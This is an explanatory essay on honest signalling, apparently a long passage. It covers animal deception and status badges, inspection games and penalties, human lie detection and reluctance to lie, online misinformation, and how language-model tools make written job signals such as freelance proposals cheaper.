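| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Always gives (48%) | Never signals (82%) |

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives the relative no incentive to signal honestly. They compare generous donors to animals that help others without being asked, such as primates that care for one another's young.

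Their results do not support such a broad conclusion, because the donor's best choice did not depend on the relative's need under any of these payoffs. In the first row, giving reduces the donor's chance of survival by 0.8, while saving even a thirsty relative is worth only 0.5 to it. In the second row, giving reduces the donor's chance of survival by 0.1, but helping a relative that is not thirsty is worth 0.72. In the third row, the corresponding figures are 0.05 and about 0.23. A donor that knew exactly how thirsty its relative was would have behaved the same way, so it had no use for a signal.

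The relative was also either always thirsty or never thirsty within a run, and the learning programs based their choices on what both players had done in the previous round. The argument that signalling is never worthwhile has a similar gap, because it compares signalling with silence while holding the donor's action fixed. An honest signal is worth sending only because it changes what the donor does. The experiment does show that signals can disappear when receivers have no use for them, even if the two sides remain generous to each other.

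### Cheating among animals

Fork-tailed drongos are African birds that warn pied babblers about predators but also give false alarms to steal their food. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, babblers have to tolerate the false alarms because responding to drongos improves their defence against predators. Suppose ignoring a real warning harms a babbler 20 times as much as losing its food to a false one. Babblers that cannot tell the calls apart should respond until false alarms outnumber true ones by 20 to 1. Beyond that ratio, they should ignore drongos, and further false alarms would gain the drongos no food.

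Neighbouring Siberian jays sometimes intrude on a group's territory and give false warnings to get at its food, but the group's breeding birds often ignore them. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeders in the wild. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the call came from a former member of their group than when it came from a neighbour or a stranger. This fits the idea that frequent cheats lose their influence, although the experiment varied how familiar the callers were, not how often they had lied.

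Some animals cheat with their appearance. Male-coloured females of the blue-tailed damselfly may avoid harmful mating attempts because males do not immediately recognise them as females. Vos, Komdeur and Hammers (2018), in *Frequency‐dependent resemblance of male‐colored females to males in a damselfly*, compared six populations and found that these females looked more like males where they made up a larger share of all females. One explanation is that a poor imitation works only while imitators are rare, because males become wary of them as they become more common. Vos and colleagues did not measure how much the females benefited from the resemblance.

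Some female white-necked jacobin hummingbirds have the bright plumage of males. Other hummingbirds attack them less, so they get better access to nectar. In 2025, a team that included Zollman and Bergstrom combined existing data on the birds' behaviour with a model and concluded that the birds are probably at a hybrid equilibrium. Zollman told the University of Washington that if all females looked like males, "they would end up being disbelieved". Johndrow notes in *Cloaked in Color* that such evidence of hybrid equilibria in nature is rare.

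Receivers do not always become more sceptical when cheating increases. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that both apparently deceptive alarms and responses to alarms became more frequent when competition for food was high. The study found too little evidence that the monkeys had any defence against deception. The calls may have expressed general alertness or distress, in which case the monkeys had little deception to resist.

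In some systems, cheating may not last. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models plants that can warn one another of attack through the fungi that connect their roots. A plant might gain by sending a false warning, because its competitors would waste resources on defence. In the model, selection then favoured plants that ignored warnings, so false warnings were temporary. Nobody has tested whether real plants send them.

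Hybrid equilibria are hard to identify in the field because they can look like honest signalling with random errors. Kane and Zollman suggest checking whether only some low types signal and only some receivers respond to the signal. Even this variation may be ambiguous. The biologist Hugh Drummond told Quanta Magazine that blue-footed boobies sometimes ignore a chick's intense begging for up to 20 minutes before feeding it. The parents might be responding unpredictably, as they would at a hybrid equilibrium, or waiting until they have digested the food enough to bring it up.

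## How do detection and punishment restrain cheats?

Babblers put up with the drongos' false alarms because they cannot tell them from real ones. Other receivers can check a signal. For example, a buyer can have a mechanic inspect a car, and a court can fine an owner who lied about it. Checks and fines give a cheat something to lose even when sending the signal takes no money or effort.

The owner of a bad car gains $5,500 by selling it as sound. Suppose an owner who is caught lying gains nothing and pays a fine of $22,000. If buyers uncover one lie in ten, an owner who lies gains $2,750 on average. If they uncover three in ten, the owner loses $2,750 on average. The owner breaks even when buyers uncover one lie in five.

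In general, let *G* be the gain from undetected cheating, *P* the penalty for a cheat who is caught, and *d* the probability of detection. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *P* < 0

which means that

*d* > *G*/(*G* + *P*)

If the gain from cheating is 1 and the penalty is 4, receivers must catch more than 20% of cheats to keep signals honest. If the penalty is 9, they need to catch only a little more than 10%. A larger penalty therefore lets receivers check less, provided that their checking doesn't depend on how much cheating they expect. A speed camera meets this condition because it measures every passing car whether or not anyone is speeding. But a car buyer has to pay a mechanic to inspect the car, and will do so only if there is a fair chance that the owner is lying.

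### When receivers choose whether to check

Game theorists study this choice with the *inspection game*, which they have also applied to tax audits, fare evasion and arms control. Suppose a check costs the receiver *k* and always exposes a cheat, and catching a cheat benefits the receiver by *L*. If a fraction *x* of signals are false, a check brings an average benefit of *xL*, so checking is worthwhile only if *x* is greater than *k*/*L*.

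Let *k* be 0.05 and *L* be 1. If nobody cheated, every check would waste 0.05, and receivers would stop checking. Signallers could then cheat safely. If everyone cheated, every check would bring a benefit of 1, so receivers would check everything and cheating would stop paying. The only equilibrium lies between these extremes, where both sides are indifferent:

cheating rate = *k*/*L* = 5%

inspection rate = *G*/(*G* + *P*) = 20%

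At these rates, a receiver that checks 100 signals loses 5 from checking and gains 5 from catching five cheats. A cheat gains 1 four times in five and loses 4 one time in five, so cheating averages zero, the same as being honest. Checking cannot eliminate cheating, because receivers would have no reason to check if nobody cheated.

If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, cheating is no longer worthwhile at the old inspection rate, so it declines and receivers check less. At the new equilibrium, the inspection rate is 10% and the cheating rate has returned to 5%. The equilibrium cheating rate depends only on the receivers' payoffs, which the penalty does not affect. Similarly, in the hybrid equilibrium, raising the cost of a false signal makes receivers more trusting but does not change the number of cheats.

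Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call this result the central paradox of law enforcement. George Tsebelis used the game to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", his term for treating an opponent who responds to one's choices as if they were a force of nature. A driver who treats the probability of being caught as fixed makes this mistake, because the police patrol more when more people speed.

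Cheating does fall when checking takes less from the receiver's payoff. If a check reduced that payoff by 0.01 instead of 0.05, only 1% of signals would be false, and receivers would still check 20% of all signals. Less accurate checks increase cheating. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version of the game in which an inspection may miss a cheat. If checks still reduced the payoff by 0.05 but caught only half of the cheats examined, receivers would have to check 40% of signals to deter cheating, and 10% of signals would be false.

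The size of the penalty matters when checks are very inaccurate. Suppose a check detects only 15% of cheats. With a penalty of 4, receivers must catch 20% of cheats to deter cheating, so even checking every signal would not be enough, and everyone who could gain by cheating would cheat. With a penalty of 9, receivers would need to catch only 10%, and the cheating rate would fall to a third. Once the penalty is large enough to make deterrence possible, raising it further does not change the cheating rate.

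Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that harsher penalties can also work because real populations are finite. In their model, people copy others who are doing better. In an infinitely large population, the rates of cheating and inspection circle the equilibrium forever. In a finite one, chance eventually leads everyone to behave alike, which leaves no other behaviour to copy. Cheating was likely to die out when penalties were high or barely outweighed the gain from cheating, and most likely to take over when penalties were intermediate.

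When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. Cheating took over if it started below *k*/*L* and died out if it started above. These outcomes are permanent only because nobody in the model tries a strategy they have not seen someone else use. A single newcomer who experimented with cheating could restart the cycle.

### What changes if receivers can commit?

If receivers could commit to checking slightly more than 20% of signals, whatever signallers did, a penalty of 4 would make cheaters lose on average, so nobody would cheat. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this *leadership*, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The table compares the results for 1,000 signals. The receivers' loss includes 1 for each cheat they miss and 0.05 for each check.

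| Penalty | Can receivers commit? | Checks | False signals | Cheats missed | Receivers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 200 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 9 | No | 100 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 | Yes | Just over 200 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | Yes | Just over 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A harsher penalty lets receivers spend less on checks. They keep this saving only if they can commit to checking; otherwise, they lose the same amount to the additional cheats they miss. But when they do commit, every check finds an honest signaller, so they are tempted to stop. A promise to keep checking is credible only if something prevents receivers from breaking it, such as a law that fixes the number of audits or a contract with a mechanic who has already been paid.

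A limit on the number of checks weakens commitment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who has to spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period, and the other party can count them. The simplest case has one visit and two days. The other party wants to commit only one violation, and gains 1 if it succeeds or loses 1 if the inspector catches it.

If the inspector visits on the first day with probability ⅓, a violation then brings an average payoff of ⅓. Waiting also brings ⅓, because one time in three the inspector has already used the visit and a violation on the second day is safe. If the inspector commits to visiting on the first day slightly more often than this, the other party does better by waiting. Von Stengel finds more generally that an inspector's commitment keeps the other party honest only as long as inspections remain.

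Commitment may also take away some of the receiver's useful flexibility. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach consider cases where enforcement can repair the harm an offence has done. An enforcer must then choose between committing in advance, which influences how many people offend, and waiting to see how much harm there is before deciding how much to enforce.

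### Badges of status

A rival can test an animal's claim to strength by fighting it. Some animals make this claim with a *badge of status*, a marking that shows rank or fighting ability. In 1975 the biologist Sievert Rohwer proposed that badges explain why plumage varies so much between individuals in some bird species. If two strangers can see which is stronger, they can avoid a fight.

Biologists generally think that badges cost little to grow, as Tibbetts (2006) notes in *Badges of status in worker and gyne Polistes dominulus wasps*. A patch of black pigment does not slow a bird down as a long tail might. Badges are therefore a good test of whether punishment can keep signals honest, because the cost of growing a strong animal's badge would not stop a weak animal from wearing it.

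Female paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominulus* have black facial spots that vary between individuals. In spring, several females may found a nest together and fight over rank, which determines how much each one reproduces, works and eats. In the northern United States, females with more numerous and wavier spots, which researchers call more "broken" patterns, tend to be larger and to dominate others.

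In 2004 Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' facial spots more broken and others' less broken. Milius reported in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that unpainted wasps fought for an unusually long time with rivals whose spots had been altered. Paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern had no such effect.

This result left open how a wasp recognises a false badge. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether wasps compare a rival's face with its behaviour. They painted some wasps to look as strong as the top quarter of the population and gave others a hormone mimic that makes wasps behave more dominantly. A third group received both treatments. A fourth, the control group, received a harmless solvent and paint that did not make them look stronger.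 In each of 81 trials, one of these wasps spent two hours with an untreated stranger of about the same size.

| Face | Behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Little aggression from the rival, and stable ranks |
| Painted to look stronger | Natural | More aggression from the rival, and ranks that were more likely to reverse |
| Natural | More dominant | No extra aggression, but more contests that ended without a winner |
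| Painted to look stronger | More dominant | Little aggression from the rival, and stable ranks |

If the painted pattern itself had provoked attacks, rivals would also have attacked the wasps in the last row. Instead, rivals seem to have responded to the mismatch between a strong-looking face and weak behaviour.

The experiment shows that a bluffer faces a penalty once a rival has tested it, but not whether the deterrence condition holds in nature. Two wasps kept in a container for two hours could easily test each other, so detection was unusually likely. Tibbetts and Izzo measured aggression and rank, but not how many offspring a bluffer would gain or lose.

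According to Tibbetts and Izzo, wild wasps seem to trust a rival's face, even a false one, in brief contests over things of little value, but challenge the rival when the prize is valuable. The inspection game predicts this. A wasp's face does not change during its adult life, so a rival is equally likely to be a bluffer in both kinds of contest. If 5% of faces are false and a test harms the tester by 0.05 units, testing is worthwhile only when exposing a bluffer brings a benefit of more than 1 unit.

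### Fish that attack a false stripe

*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes a similar experiment on the Princess of Burundi, a cooperative cichlid fish whose black facial stripe can darken or pale within seconds at little cost. When pairs of fish fought over a territory, the losers' stripes turned pale. The researchers then artificially darkened or paled the stripes of some fish, gave others a sham treatment and let each fish see itself in a mirror.

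Fish attacked reflections with darkened stripes 2.6 times as much as the controls' reflections, and those with paled stripes 1.5 times as much. The study concludes that fish punish false signals of both strength and weakness. Darkened reflections would have drawn the fewest attacks if dark stripes simply frightened rivals, and paled reflections would have drawn no more than the controls' if fish challenged only exaggeration.

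The mirror complicates this conclusion because a reflection is exactly as aggressive as the fish in front of it, so the fish never met a rival that looked strong and then behaved weakly. The altered stripes were also darker or paler than any of the controls' stripes, so the fish may have attacked because the stripes looked strange. The stripe showed a fish's current willingness to fight, which can change from minute to minute. Its darkness at the start of a fight did not predict who would win, so it is not a badge of status in the usual sense.

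### How strong is the evidence for badges?

The wasp's badge varies greatly from place to place. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, compared faces from Michigan, New York, Hungary, Italy and two sites in Ukraine. Italian wasps had the least broken patterns. Earlier studies had found that many queens in Spain and Italy have plain yellow faces with no black spots. Where most queens look the same, a rival can learn little about their strength from their faces. The species is native to Europe and has recently become common in the United States, so much of the best evidence for the badge comes from places where the wasp is new.

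The comparison also casts doubt on whether punishment alone keeps the badge honest. In Italy and Hungary, wasps with a parasite had patterns that were less broken than those of wasps without one. Patterns also tended to be less broken in warmer places and in populations of smaller wasps. Tibbetts had earlier found that females born late in the season, when food is more plentiful, have more black on their faces than early-born females, after allowing for body size. If a poorly fed larva cannot develop a strong adult's face, the badge is partly an index, and fewer wasps can bluff.

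The best-known badge of status is the black bib of the male house sparrow. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 85 estimates of the relation between bib size and dominance from 13 published studies and six unpublished data sets. The average was 0.23 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.45), on a scale close to that of an ordinary correlation. An earlier meta-analysis of nine studies had found a stronger relation.

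The published estimates averaged about 0.4, whereas the unpublished ones were indistinguishable from zero. The published estimates also shrank over the years. Both patterns suggest that journals favoured studies that found large effects.

These results do not rule out a weak signal. Half of the estimates came from groups of six males or fewer, too small to detect a modest correlation reliably. A badge should also matter most between strangers, but the birds in these studies got to know one another while researchers recorded their contests. Even so, the bib looks like a poor guide to dominance. If it is, there is little honesty to explain, because a rival would gain little by responding to the bib.

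The doubts extend beyond sparrows. A 2024 meta-analysis by Ruckman and colleagues found that more colourful or darker animals tend to be more aggressive, and suggested badges of status as the most likely explanation. In *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status*, Sánchez‐Tójar and D'Amelio (2026) found a coding error in the meta-analysis and rechecked 11 of its 74 studies, eight of which had problems. After corrections, the average correlation was 0.19, but results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a strong relation in either direction. The original literature search had also missed all 13 published sparrow studies. Sánchez‐Tójar and D'Amelio conclude that the badge hypothesis remains unsettled.

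### Who pays for punishing?

A wasp that attacks a bluffer spends energy and risks injury, and other wasps may benefit more than it does. In the inspection game, suppose exposing a cheat is worth 1 in total but ten receivers share the benefit equally. The receiver that checks gets only 0.1, so checking is not worthwhile until half of all signals are false. Punishing a cheat can also reduce the punisher's gain. If a receiver gets the whole benefit of 1 but loses 0.5 by punishing, it is left with 0.5, and the cheating rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

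*Evolution of honest signaling by social punishment* uses the Sir Philip Sidney game to examine whether punishment can evolve when it lowers the punisher's own fitness. Tibbetts and Izzo avoid this problem by arguing that wasps attack bluffers for their own benefit, not to keep the signal honest. A wasp whose rival looks strong but acts weak can gain a higher rank by continuing to fight. The attack harms the bluffer and may also deter bluffing in general.

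If punishers profit from the penalty, a larger penalty reduces cheating because it gives them more reason to check. Suppose the receiver collects the fine. With a fine of 4, catching a cheat is worth 5 instead of 1, and the cheating rate falls from 5% to 1%. With a fine of 9, the rate falls to 0.5%.

Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, built a computer model, loosely inspired by the wasps, in which punishers profit in this way. It has 3,000 agents in three castes of high, medium and low aggression, and 85% of them start as deceivers. In each encounter, one agent sees another's signal and decides whether to fight or flee. The more aggressive agent wins a fight. An honest loser forfeits a share of its resources that depends on the winner's caste, and a dishonest loser forfeits a further quarter. Newcomers replace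 agents that run out of resources, and each newcomer copies the signalling strategy of a successful member of the same caste.

Under the harshest penalties, deception almost disappeared over the course of two million encounters. Clark and Kimbrough then halved the penalties, the agents' starting resources and the cost of fleeing. Deception still vanished from the middle caste, but about a third of the high caste kept deceiving. When all three were set to a tenth of their original values, the high caste did not become more honest. Clark and Kimbrough conclude that moderate punishment allows honest and deceptive signalling to coexist.

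The details of the model do not support this conclusion well. Each encounter changes the resources only of the agent that sees the signal, so deception carries a penalty but brings the deceiver no direct gain. Deception survived mainly because selection was slow. In the high caste, an average of only one agent per run was replaced under the lightest penalties, compared with about 10,000 under the harshest. With almost no newcomers to copy a better strategy, the caste could hardly have become more honest under light penalties, even if honesty was advantageous.

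## What keeps people truthful when lying is easy?

A false sentence takes no more effort to say than a true one. When speaker and listener want the same outcome, talk can still be honest because the speaker has nothing to gain by lying. But people also listen to salespeople, job applicants and rivals, who often have something to gain. If these speakers tell the truth anyway, it must be because of what listeners would do afterwards or because they are reluctant to lie.

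### Do listeners check what they hear?

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some of these assess whether the speaker both knows the subject and is willing to share that knowledge, so trust can vary with the topic and the occasion. In one of their examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

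Listeners also assess the message itself. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall related beliefs, and can then notice contradictions with little extra effort. Suppose a listener thinks Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says that Gil is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so the listener must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument, which the listener can judge without trusting the speaker.

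Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and they consider what others have told them about an informant's character. By age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

Adults also pass their judgements on as gossip, so a lie told to one person can damage the speaker's standing with people who never heard it. Gossip is most reliable in small groups, where many people know the person being discussed and can compare their impressions. Sperber and colleagues warn that people in larger populations often accept a reputation only because others do. They also describe several of their assumptions about vigilance as rather speculative.

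In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Levine argues that listeners believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. They usually do not consider that a speaker might be lying. Levine once attributed this to lazy thinking, but he now considers it useful because communication needs a presumption of honesty and most people are honest most of the time.

An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show that people believe a statement before they evaluate it. Participants saw statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during a "false" signal tended to remember the statement as true. But, as Sperber and colleagues point out, they had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other psychologists later used statements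 whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice a reason for suspicion without already watching for one. They compare conversation to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide because they all pay some attention to each other. Levine could reply that people don't need to watch for some triggers, such as a warning from a friend. But a contradiction arouses suspicion only if the listener compares the new claim with what they already believe.

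In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with another rival, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people use whatever information they have to judge whether a speaker is lying. The two theories propose very different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not show which is right.

### How well do people spot lies?

Even suspicious listeners are poor at recognising a lie as they hear it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

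These figures mean people also mistook 39% of truths for lies. If the same rates held where one statement in ten was a lie, a listener who heard 1,000 statements would suspect 47 of the 100 lies and 351 of the 900 truths. Only 12% of the suspected statements would be lies, so the listener's suspicion would be almost useless as evidence.

Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. People may look for the wrong signs of lying, or liars may give few signs. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations and concluded that the main problem is that the signs are weak.

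Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speaker or had special aids. Their figures therefore describe how well people judge a stranger's honesty on the spot, from words and manner. Outside the laboratory, a listener may learn the truth later from a document, a third person or the way things turn out.

### Why weak detection can be enough

Suppose a car mechanic makes $100 in profit on each honest visit and could make another $300 by charging for an unneeded repair. The customer has a 95% chance of coming back after each visit, so the mechanic can expect 0.95/0.05, or 19, further visits, worth $1,900 in all. A customer who discovers a lie never returns, but the mechanic keeps the $300.

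Let *d* be the probability that the customer discovers the lie. Lying then loses the mechanic *d* × $1,900 of future profit on average, so honesty pays if

*d* > 300/1,900 = 16%

The lost business does the work of the fine in the deterrence condition. In general, if a lie gains *G*, each honest visit brings a profit of *v*, and the customer returns with probability *δ*, honesty pays if

*d* > *G*(1 − *δ*)/(*δv*)

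The same threshold applies to a mechanic who plans to lie at every visit. Even if each lie has only a 16% chance of being detected, the chance of telling ten without being caught is less than one in five.

A passing tourist has less protection. If the customer has only a 10% chance of returning, the future business is worth about $11 to the mechanic, and even certain detection would not deter a $300 lie. Gossip gives customers more protection. If a customer who discovers a lie persuades four other regulars to leave as well, the mechanic could lose $9,500, and detecting little more than 3% of lies is enough to deter them.

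This works only if customers rarely accuse an honest mechanic. Suppose the customer judged the mechanic by manner alone, with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found, and left for good whenever the mechanic seemed to be lying. The customer would suspect an honest mechanic at 39% of visits and a lying one at 47%. The customer would soon leave either way, so a lie would cost the mechanic only about $18 in future profit.

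Customers therefore do better to believe the mechanic at first, much as Levine describes, and to react when they learn the facts. They also need to remember who deceived them and tell others, as Sperber and colleagues suggest people do.

### Reluctance to lie

Many people tell the truth even when nobody can punish them for lying. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, Gneezy (2005) paired anonymous players and told one of them, the sender, what each of two options would pay both players. The receiver, who did not know the payments, chose an option after reading a message from the sender claiming which one would pay the receiver more. In a version without messages, other participants chose between the same payments directly.

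| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the extra money openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Concern for the other player explains part of this restraint, since people were less willing to take $1 when doing so cost the other player $10. But in every row, fewer people lied for the money than took it openly. If the two groups of participants were otherwise alike, about half of those who would have taken the money were unwilling to lie for it.

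Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, argue that these senders may have disliked letting the receiver down rather than lying itself. Their theory would also explain why people lie without discomfort in many other situations.

Another kind of experiment has no receiver. A participant rolls a die or flips a coin in private, reports the result and gets more money for a higher report. The researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they know what results to expect from an honest group. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries.

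The average report scored 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payment. If people were paid the number they reported rolling on a die, in dollars, an honest group would average $3.50 and a group that always claimed the maximum would average $6. A score of 0.23 corresponds to about $4.10, so people gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

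The finding held in studies where the maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Participants who reported repeatedly did not learn to lie more. Some people also seem to have lied, but by less than they could have. In experiments with six possible results, people reported the second-best result more often than would happen by chance.

Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why people refrain from lying. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the chance of winning from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points.

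A dislike of lying cannot explain this by itself, because the lie is the same in both cases. But a claim to have won looks more suspicious when winning is unlikely. Suppose 40% of losers lie. Among 100 people with a 10% chance of winning, 10 would win and 36 would falsely say they had, so 78% of the claims would be false. With a 60% chance of winning, only 21% would be false, so a liar would attract less suspicion.

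People also lied less when a computer made the draw and recorded the true result, even though the researchers could not link that result to a named person. But changing participants' beliefs about how often others reported a win had no detectable effect. Abeler and colleagues compared many possible explanations with the evidence. Only two were consistent with it, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

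This reluctance has limits. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) note in *Incentives and Cheating* that in games with a receiver, like Gneezy's, people lie more when they have more to gain. All these experiments involved modest sums, so they provide little evidence of how people behave when they could gain a fortune by lying.

### Hedges and deniability

Speakers can also hedge to reduce what they stand to lose if a claim proves false. In *How online misinformation works*, a philosopher's analysis based on signalling theory, Marsili (2025) describes hedging as a trade-off. Saying "maybe" instead of "certainly" makes a claim less persuasive, but damages the speaker's reputation less if the claim is wrong.

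The mechanic could say that the car *may* need the repair. Suppose 16% of the customers who pay for the repair later learn it was unnecessary, but half of them forgive the mechanic, who never claimed to be certain. The mechanic then loses only 8% of the customers who paid, which is below the threshold for deterrence. The hedge may persuade fewer customers, but the mechanic profits on average from those it does persuade.

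Speakers can also leave their meaning ambiguous. In an example by James Lee and Steven Pinker, a driver suggests to a police officer that it might be best to take care of the ticket on the spot, without a lot of paperwork. A corrupt officer will recognise the offer of a bribe, but if the officer is honest, the driver can deny having offered one. According to Marsili, the denial only has to be consistent with the driver's words, even if it isn't believable.

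### What changes online?

Social media make deniable messages easy to send. Cardiff University's *Sharing bullshit on social media* compares reposting to spreading a rumour, because both pass on what someone else supposedly said. A repost takes only one click. Donald Trump answered "All it was is a retweet" when an interviewer challenged him about false crime statistics he had retweeted.

Reposts may be less persuasive than direct posts, just as hedged claims are less persuasive than confident ones. In *Posting and Reposting*, Marsili, Lana-Blond and Kneer (2025) used four studies to test whether reposting something harms a person's reputation less than posting it. Marsili reports tentative support for a trade-off in which reposters are less accountable but also less influential. Reposting would increase the total amount of misinformation people believe only if the greater number of reposts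 outweighed their weaker influence, and whether it does is still a matter of argument.

Marsili also corrects a popular claim that 59% of users repost links without reading them. People usually cite a study for this figure, but its researchers never made that claim and told him that unread posts were only about 15% of their data.

Marsili's argument about anonymity follows from how reputation works, and he supports it mainly with examples. Anonymous speakers have no reputation to lose. Those who keep the same pseudonym can build a reputation worth protecting, but losing it need not affect the rest of their lives. Publishers can also divide their reputation among many names. Marsili cites a network of more than 400 fake news sites run by a single operator. If readers don't know the sites are connected, exposing one doesn't harm the others.

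Listeners can trust anonymous claims less, which gives honest speakers a reason to identify themselves. Some users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, post dated photographs or use codes that let others recognise them. Wikipedia stays reliable despite its many anonymous and pseudonymous contributors because other editors check their work.

According to one argument, information overload makes lying less risky because people who see more claims from more sources can check fewer of them. Some studies have found that overload makes people more vulnerable to misinformation, but Marsili acknowledges that nobody has established whether vigilance is harder online. Losing sight of a speaker's face and gestures doesn't matter much, because they are poor guides to lying.

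Research on news judgements finds that people mistake true news for false more often than they mistake false news for true. This misplaced suspicion makes honesty less rewarding, as it does when a customer keeps suspecting an honest mechanic.

Marsili also suggests, following the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that counting likes and followers turns conversation into a game in which popularity matters more than truth, though he describes this as mainly conjecture. Experiments do show that rewards can influence what people share. In one study, paying people to share accurate headlines increased the proportion of shared headlines that were true, and the effect lasted after the payments stopped.

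Other features of online communication make lying riskier. A lie told to thousands of followers has more potential critics than one told to a friend, and anyone can search for old posts. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts with a record of spreading misinformation, and the amount circulating on the platform fell. The researchers who measured the fall could not fully separate the effect of the removals from that of the attack.

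## What happens when machines make a costly signal cheap?

Writing a polished cover letter for a particular job used to take time and some skill, so employers could learn something from the letter's quality, whether or not its claims were true. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can now write one in seconds. Whether employers can still learn anything from the letter depends on whose time and effort the tool saves.

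### Cheaper for everyone or only for some

In Spence's job market model, a unit of schooling costs a low type 1 and a high type ½, and passing for a high type raises the wage by 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the types. Suppose a tool makes schooling ten times cheaper for everyone. A requirement of 1.5 units now costs a low type only 0.15, so everyone meets it. If people can complete ten times as much schooling, a requirement between 10 and 20 units separates the types again. At 10 units, high types spend 0.5, the same as they used to spend at 1 unit.

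If a tool gives low types the same signalling cost as high types, no required level of the signal can separate them. A tool that only high types know how to use widens the gap in cost between them and makes honest signalling less costly.

| Effect of the tool | Low type's cost per unit | High type's cost per unit | Requirements that separate the types | Least that high types must spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
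| No tool | 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| Everyone's cost falls tenfold | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 to 20 | 0.5 |
| Low types get the high types' cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | None | – |
| Only the high types' cost falls tenfold | 1 | 0.05 | 1 to 20 | 0.05 |

Written signals have a further problem because there is a limit to how good a letter can be. Suppose that limit is 3 units. After a tenfold fall in everyone's costs, the best possible letter costs a low type 0.3. If half of all applicants are high types and everyone sends such a letter, employers pay each applicant the average product of 1.5, which is 0.5 more than they pay a known low type. This gain exceeds the cost of the letter, so low types send it too. To keep them out, employers would have to require at least 10 units, which is more than any letter can reach.

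In this example, nobody is worse off than under the old requirement of 1.5 units. High types now keep 1.35 after their costs instead of 1.25, and low types keep 1.2 instead of 1. Losing the signal does more damage when it matters who does which job, and measuring that damage requires data from a real market.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. Applicants send a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who has used it.

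To measure how well workers tailored their proposals, Galdin and Silbert had a language model rate each one as poor, adequate or good on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details, avoided stock phrases and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The first five counted double, or nothing if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer. Scores ran from 0 to 18. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job description and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

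Employers seem to have valued this small effort. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between an applicant and the average, improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when most prices were around $150. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months after late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
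| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $26 | $15 |
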